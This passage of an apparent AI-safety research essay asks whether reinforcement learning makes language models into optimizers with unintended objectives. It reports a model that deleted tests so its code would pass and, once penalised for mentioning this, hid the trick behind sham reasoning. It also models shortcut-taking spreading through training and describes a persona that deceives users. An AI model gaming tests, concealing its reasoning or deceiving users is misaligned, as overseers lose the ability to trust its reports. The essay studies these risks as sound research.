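To find out, a laboratory could run the same system on the same problems with copies of the model from different points in reinforcement learning, giving each copy the same checker, computing power and number of agents. The earliest copy would need a little fine-tuning to use the tools, since a raw base model may not follow the instructions. If only the later copies found constructions like the new code, the laboratory could measure the probability that the earlier ones assigned to the decisive steps. That would help to distinguish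 an idea the base model would occasionally produce from one it would almost never reach.

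## Does reinforcement learning install an optimizer?

Much of the evidence so far favors sharpening or composition, and someone worried about mesa-optimizers might find that comforting. The reassuring argument would run like this:

1. An optimizer needs a search procedure.
2. Reinforcement learning adds no new search procedure to a language model.
3. So reinforcement learning doesn't install an optimizer.
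4. So the risk that a model will pursue an objective its designers didn't intend doesn't come from reinforcement learning.

The first premise is true under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it leaves out systems that could cause similar trouble without searching. The other three steps are doubtful.

### Searching for an answer and recalling one

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes two ways a system can reach good answers. A *direct* optimizer compares options for each new problem, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of possible moves. An *amortized* optimizer has learned a mapping from problems to answers. The comparison happened during training, so the system now answers in one quick calculation, much as an experienced player sees a good move without working anything out.

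The essay predicts that direct and amortized optimizers will behave differently in new situations. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find a move unlike any it has played before, so its past behavior is a poor guide to what it will do. An amortized optimizer mostly generalizes from what worked in training, and it fails when it generalizes badly. It also needs far more data. A chess program that searches a tree of moves needs only the rules, while one that recalls moves has to learn from millions of games.

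GRPO makes successful answers more likely, so it appears to produce amortized systems. But the learned mapping could contain a direct optimizer if searching is the best way to get the answers right. According to the essay, this is difficult within a single pass through the network, which has a fixed number of layers and can't loop. However, a language model can loop through its own text, because every token it writes becomes input for the next pass. The chain of thought is therefore the obvious place for a reasoning model to search.

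Even so, the search a model writes out may not be what produces its answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, discusses a model trained to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind the experiment, made it answer immediately, it still followed the rule 74% to 81% of the time, depending on the prompt. If guessing would score 50%, the model kept roughly half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing when it wrote no reasoning.

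The post's explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including reasoning that merely accompanied the success. It also describes an OpenAI model that could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI penalised it for mentioning this trick, the model began to write long attempts at the real problem and then deleted the tests anyway. A reader would have seen a search for a solution, but that search didn't produce the result. These cases don't show that most chains of thought contribute nothing to the answer, though, because a model can easily make a one-rule loan decision in a single forward pass but usually can't solve a competition problem that way.

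Training can also turn search into recall. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, gave language models tasks such as planning a short delivery route, where a program can check and score any plan. In one of their methods, a search program explores many steps that the model proposes and keeps the best complete plan, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on that plan. They also estimate how large the search space effectively is. If a search with a budget of $B$ tries finds a good plan with probability $p$, the effective number of options is

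$$b = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{1/B}}$$

In an invented example, a search with 64 tries succeeds half the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, so the effective number of options falls from 93 to 28. This is a real improvement, but we can't tell from this drop whether the model now compares routes more cleverly or recalls better ones on its first guess.

A system that only recalls can still do harm. *Optimisation*, a forum post from May 2026, contrasts a hacker, who predicts which attack will break into a system, with bacteria, which become resistant to antibiotics through selection alone. Bacteria kill people without predicting anything. When conditions change, though, the hacker can work out a new attack, while selected habits tend to generalise poorly. So if a model lacked a search procedure, that would be somewhat reassuring about unfamiliar situations, but much less so about situations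 that resemble training.

### Whether training adds a search procedure

The evidence falls well short of showing that reinforcement learning adds no new search procedure. Yue and colleagues found that base models eventually reach most of the answers that trained models reach, but pass@k compares only answers, not the procedures that produced them. The studies that examined the networks themselves used small models and didn't look for a search procedure, and most of the controlled tasks gave the model nothing to search through.

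There is also no general reason why reinforcement learning couldn't build a search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the box-pushing Sokoban agent mentioned earlier. Its training was *model-free*, meaning nobody gave it a planner or a built-in model of the game. They found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering those plans changed its moves. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Its planning method strongly resembled a search that works forward and backward at once.

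The Sokoban agent shows that reward alone can produce search, but a language model's situation differs. The agent trained on a single game, and its network repeats its calculation several times before each move, a loop that a single pass through a language model lacks. The agent also had no earlier training to build on. A language model that can already write out trial and error has an easier way to earn reward, so I expect training to strengthen that ability before it builds a search inside the network.

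The bigger problem is that composition doesn't count as a "new" search procedure in the strict sense, because it only joins skills that the base model already has. Yet joined parts can do something that none of them does alone. A thermometer, a switch and a heater regulate a room's temperature only when someone wires them together. Similarly, a base model that can propose an equation, notice a wrong total and start again, but hardly ever does these things in sequence, isn't running a search. If training links the skills, the model generates candidates and tests them against a target, as Setlur and Kumar describe. Training would then have turned the model into an optimizer without adding a new search procedure in the strict sense.

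### Making a rare procedure the default

Now suppose that the base model already has the whole procedure. Training can still change how often the model uses it.

A hypothetical task requires 20 correct steps. At each step, the model can write the first thing that comes up, which is right 70% of the time, or search by trying several options and checking them, which is right 98% of the time. The base model searches at 5% of steps and the trained model at 95%, and nothing else differs. The base model then gets 71.4% of steps right on average and completes the task about once in 840 tries. The trained model gets 96.6% of steps right and completes the task about half the time.

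This would count as sharpening under a repeated-sampling test, since a few thousand answers from the base model would very probably include a success. But the base model searches at all 20 steps in only about one answer in $10^{26}$, while the trained model does so in 36% of its answers. Training thus made sustained search common, although the base model could already perform each step.

That calculation assumes that the model decides separately at each step. Real models often keep to one style for a whole answer, which is why starting an answer with "Okay" could raise OLMo-3's accuracy from 42% to 78%. If the base model instead searches throughout 5% of its answers and never in the rest, the figures look different:

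| How the model uses search | Base model succeeds | Trained model succeeds | Base model answers with search at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At scattered steps | 0.12% | 50% | about 1 in $10^{26}$ |
| Throughout some answers | 3.4% | 63% | 5% |

If some of the base model's answers already contain a complete search, researchers can learn what the trained model will do by reading those samples. But if the samples contain only scattered steps, nobody could observe a long search until training had produced one.

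Frequent search can also make an existing flaw more serious. Suppose an agent writes programs until one passes a set of tests. Each program has a 2% chance of passing because it works and a 1% chance of passing through a shortcut, such as storing the expected outputs. An agent that tries once submits a shortcut 1% of the time. An agent that tries up to 100 times submits one 32% of the time, even though shortcuts make up a third of the passing programs in both cases.

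### What the search aims at

The last step of the reassuring argument wrongly assumes that a new objective requires a new search. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring function, the program searches exactly as it did before but now plays to lose. Training could similarly change a language model's criterion for success without changing its method of trial and error.

A new search could also have a harmless objective. In a Countdown puzzle, the model tests each equation against a target number in the prompt. If the user changes the target from 32 to 33, a model that is really searching should look for an equation that equals 33. Its objective comes from the user and lasts for one answer. Alignment researchers worry mainly about objectives that a model carries from one prompt to the next, and we can learn very little about those from puzzles.

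Ordinary sharpening could spread such an objective. Suppose that a base model handles programming tasks like a careful programmer 99% of the time, and like someone who only wants the tests to pass the other 1%. The careful style passes on 40% of tasks and the corner-cutting style on 60%. Each round of training keeps the answers that passed and trains the model to imitate their mix of styles, so the odds of corner-cutting rise by a factor of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ per round. After 12 rounds, corner-cutting accounts for 57% of answers, and after 20 rounds for 97%. Both styles were already in the base model, but the reward determined which objective came to dominate.

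If both the search and the objective come from the base model, the question becomes whether pretraining installed an optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that mesa-optimization can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including on next-word prediction. Human writing is full of people making plans and pursuing goals, so learning how people do that would help a model predict the text. An optimizer from pretraining would be no safer than one from reinforcement learning, and developers would have to start looking for it before reinforcement learning begins.

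### Whether a model would aim at reward itself

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained on reward won't necessarily want reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and drop it in the can. The agent may not have been thinking about reward, and if it wasn't, training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

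Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training doesn't necessarily produce such agents, since evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and people mostly care about other things. Another argument for expecting reward optimizers relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but those theorems require the agent to explore very widely, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

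None of this is very reassuring about unintended objectives in general. Turner points out that if the goal in training is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. An agent could come to pursue anything that reliably accompanied its reward. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the same kind of divergence from the intended objective with red doors.

The writer Gwern objected to Turner's thesis in a 2024 forum discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Gwern argues that a training algorithm with no planner in it can still produce a model that plans. In Gwern's example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose the left lever. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. A network that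 receives a history of its rewards switches to the right lever after about five failures, even though its weights no longer change.

Gwern's explanation is that the network delays switching until it has enough evidence that the levers have probably swapped. For instance, suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and the initial probability of a swap is 2%. Each failure on the left lever multiplies the odds of a swap by $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.33. The probability of a swap is 38% after four failures and 59% after five, so the network should switch after the fifth to have the better chance of a reward.

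However, Gwern also notes that once the network had solved the task, it could be replaced by a fixed rule that takes little compute and switches after a set number of failures. The rule would apply a stored policy, while the network might be calculating when to switch, and their choices in this task wouldn't reveal the difference. A researcher could separate them by changing how reliably the levers pay. If the levers paid 90% and 10% of the time, two failures would be enough evidence to switch. A network that had trained on varied odds, and had seen enough payouts to estimate the new ones, should switch sooner, while the fixed rule would still wait for five failures.

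I think Gwern and Turner disagree less than they suggest. In Gwern's example, earning reward is the whole task, so the example can't show whether the network would pursue reward or the task if the two conflicted, and Turner's definition depends on that. But Gwern is right that one can't infer a model's inner workings from the algorithm that trained it. This weakens the reassuring argument, because a model trained with GRPO could learn to search even though GRPO itself has no built-in search.

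Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, and says that it doesn't analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. All reasoning models start that way, and this matters because their pretraining data includes text about rewards, tests and graders. A model may therefore sometimes reason about how a checker will mark its answer. If that reasoning raises the score, training can strengthen it.

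### The persona selection model

The most developed case for inheritance is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters because predicting text requires some understanding of the people in it. *Post-training*, meaning all training after pretraining, then selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. If this fully explained how an AI assistant behaves, developers could predict its behavior by understanding the Assistant's personality and goals.

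Some of the support for the persona account comes from odd fine-tuning results. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. On this account, someone who quietly puts security holes in code is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. Training on the same code does not have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code, since a harmless character would also write it on request.

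Goals can also come from stories. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a standard goal for the AI in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. But the phrase already implied that the model had a secret goal, and a model that names a goal isn't necessarily pursuing it.

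Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new and mainly elicit abilities the base model already has. Marks and colleagues give this as one of two main reasons to expect that an assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from its persona, though they describe the evidence on it as poorly understood. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, but in another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch.

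The other reason is that adapting an existing character should be simpler than building a separate source of goals. A base model can already imitate agents with many different aims, and most post-training consists of conversations in which a helpful person could plausibly behave as the Assistant does. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

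They don't claim that the persona must explain everything, and they set out a range of views about what else might be there:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant like a mask.
- On the *router* view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

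The router, a mechanism that switches between characters the model can already play, is the most interesting possibility here because it needs so little that is new. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. This would be a search for the most engaging character, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. In another example, a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up, which would deceive users without any character telling a lie. Both examples are composition, because training joins existing parts, but the objective comes from the reward rather than from pretraining.

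Some evidence shows that post-training does more than select a character for conversations. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically split close to evenly between the two outcomes. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues count this against the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor of text, but it doesn't settle where the preferences come from. The network could have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, as the shoggoth view suggests, or the Assistant's traits could be leaking into other characters, which would fit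 the operating system view.

The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) are harder to explain by selection alone. After fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, assistants picked up traits from the characters they resembled. Many were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, which are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining. Later training can evidently give the Assistant new habits, although this training was imitation of text, not reinforcement learning.

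Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in programs that learned Go from random starting weights. They expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for this, so the argument from elicitation may weaken over time. Reuse might also stop being the easy option if developers train models on jobs unlike anything a person does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. But their impression, which they did not measure, is that the persona model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary also leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

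### What stronger training might do

*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* claims that reinforcement learning changes only a model's propensities. One reader objected, citing ProRL, though the later re-test found most of that model's supposedly new solutions in its starting model. The reader also pointed to AlphaZero and Atari agents, which started with no knowledge and reached superhuman play.

The post's author tentatively replied that reinforcement learning may work differently in language models than in Go. Go has simple rules and needs few concepts, so reinforcement learning can concentrate on strategy, whereas a language model needs a rich understanding of the world, which pretraining supplies more efficiently. The author admitted that harder Atari games and AlphaStar, which plays the complex strategy game StarCraft II, don't fit this explanation well.

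The earlier suggestion that training could connect existing parts in new ways belongs to a broader view in the replies, that reinforcement learning makes the easiest changes first. On this view, it makes reliable methods more common, then rewires old parts, and builds something new only when those options run out and the pressure continues. The view also holds that few training runs apply enough pressure to reach that last stage. If so, we can't learn much about long runs from short ones, because even training that would eventually build new machinery would look like sharpening at the start.

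Some people expect strong reinforcement learning to produce reasoning that is not human-like at all. Models learn personas from human text, but a reward for correct answers favors any method that works, human-like or not. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post from March 2026, calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior and argues that Anthropic's reliance on it is risky, particularly for superintelligence. The training text has no author or character with superhuman abilities for a model to copy, although a model might still use such abilities while keeping a fairly human character.

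The usual evidence for this view, unreadable chains of thought, is ambiguous. The multilingual gibberish that appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem could be reasoning in a form unfamiliar to humans. It could also be useless text that training never removed, as *Vestigial reasoning in RL* would predict, because such text isn't penalized when only the final answer is scored. To distinguish the two, researchers could delete or paraphrase the unreadable passages and let the model finish. If accuracy fell, the model had probably been using them.

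### Where an unintended objective would come from

A model could have an unintended objective whether reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model already does, combines its existing skills, or creates a new search procedure. These explanations differ in where the objective would come from, and so in which tests could find it. In every case, researchers would need situations in which the intended goal conflicts with something that accompanied it in training, because a model pursuing either one would behave identically until they conflict.

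| If training works by | The objective would come from | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Pretraining, through characters and habits in the text. The reward selects which one dominates. | Large numbers of base model samples, including samples that start with the trained model's usual opening. Conflict tests on the base model as well as the trained one. Searches of the pretraining data for the same goal. |
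| Composition | Parts from pretraining, joined by reward. The reward can determine what the model checks for and when it stops. | Conflict tests on long tasks, repeated on copies of the model from different points in training. Experiments that change the target, or cut the link between a failed check and the next attempt. Short base model samples would show only the parts. |
| A new search procedure | Reinforcement learning itself, through anything that reliably accompanied reward. | Comparisons of the network's circuits before and after training. Changes to its internal plans, as in the Sokoban study, to see which outcomes it then pursues. Conflict tests far from the training tasks. The base model's samples would be little help. |
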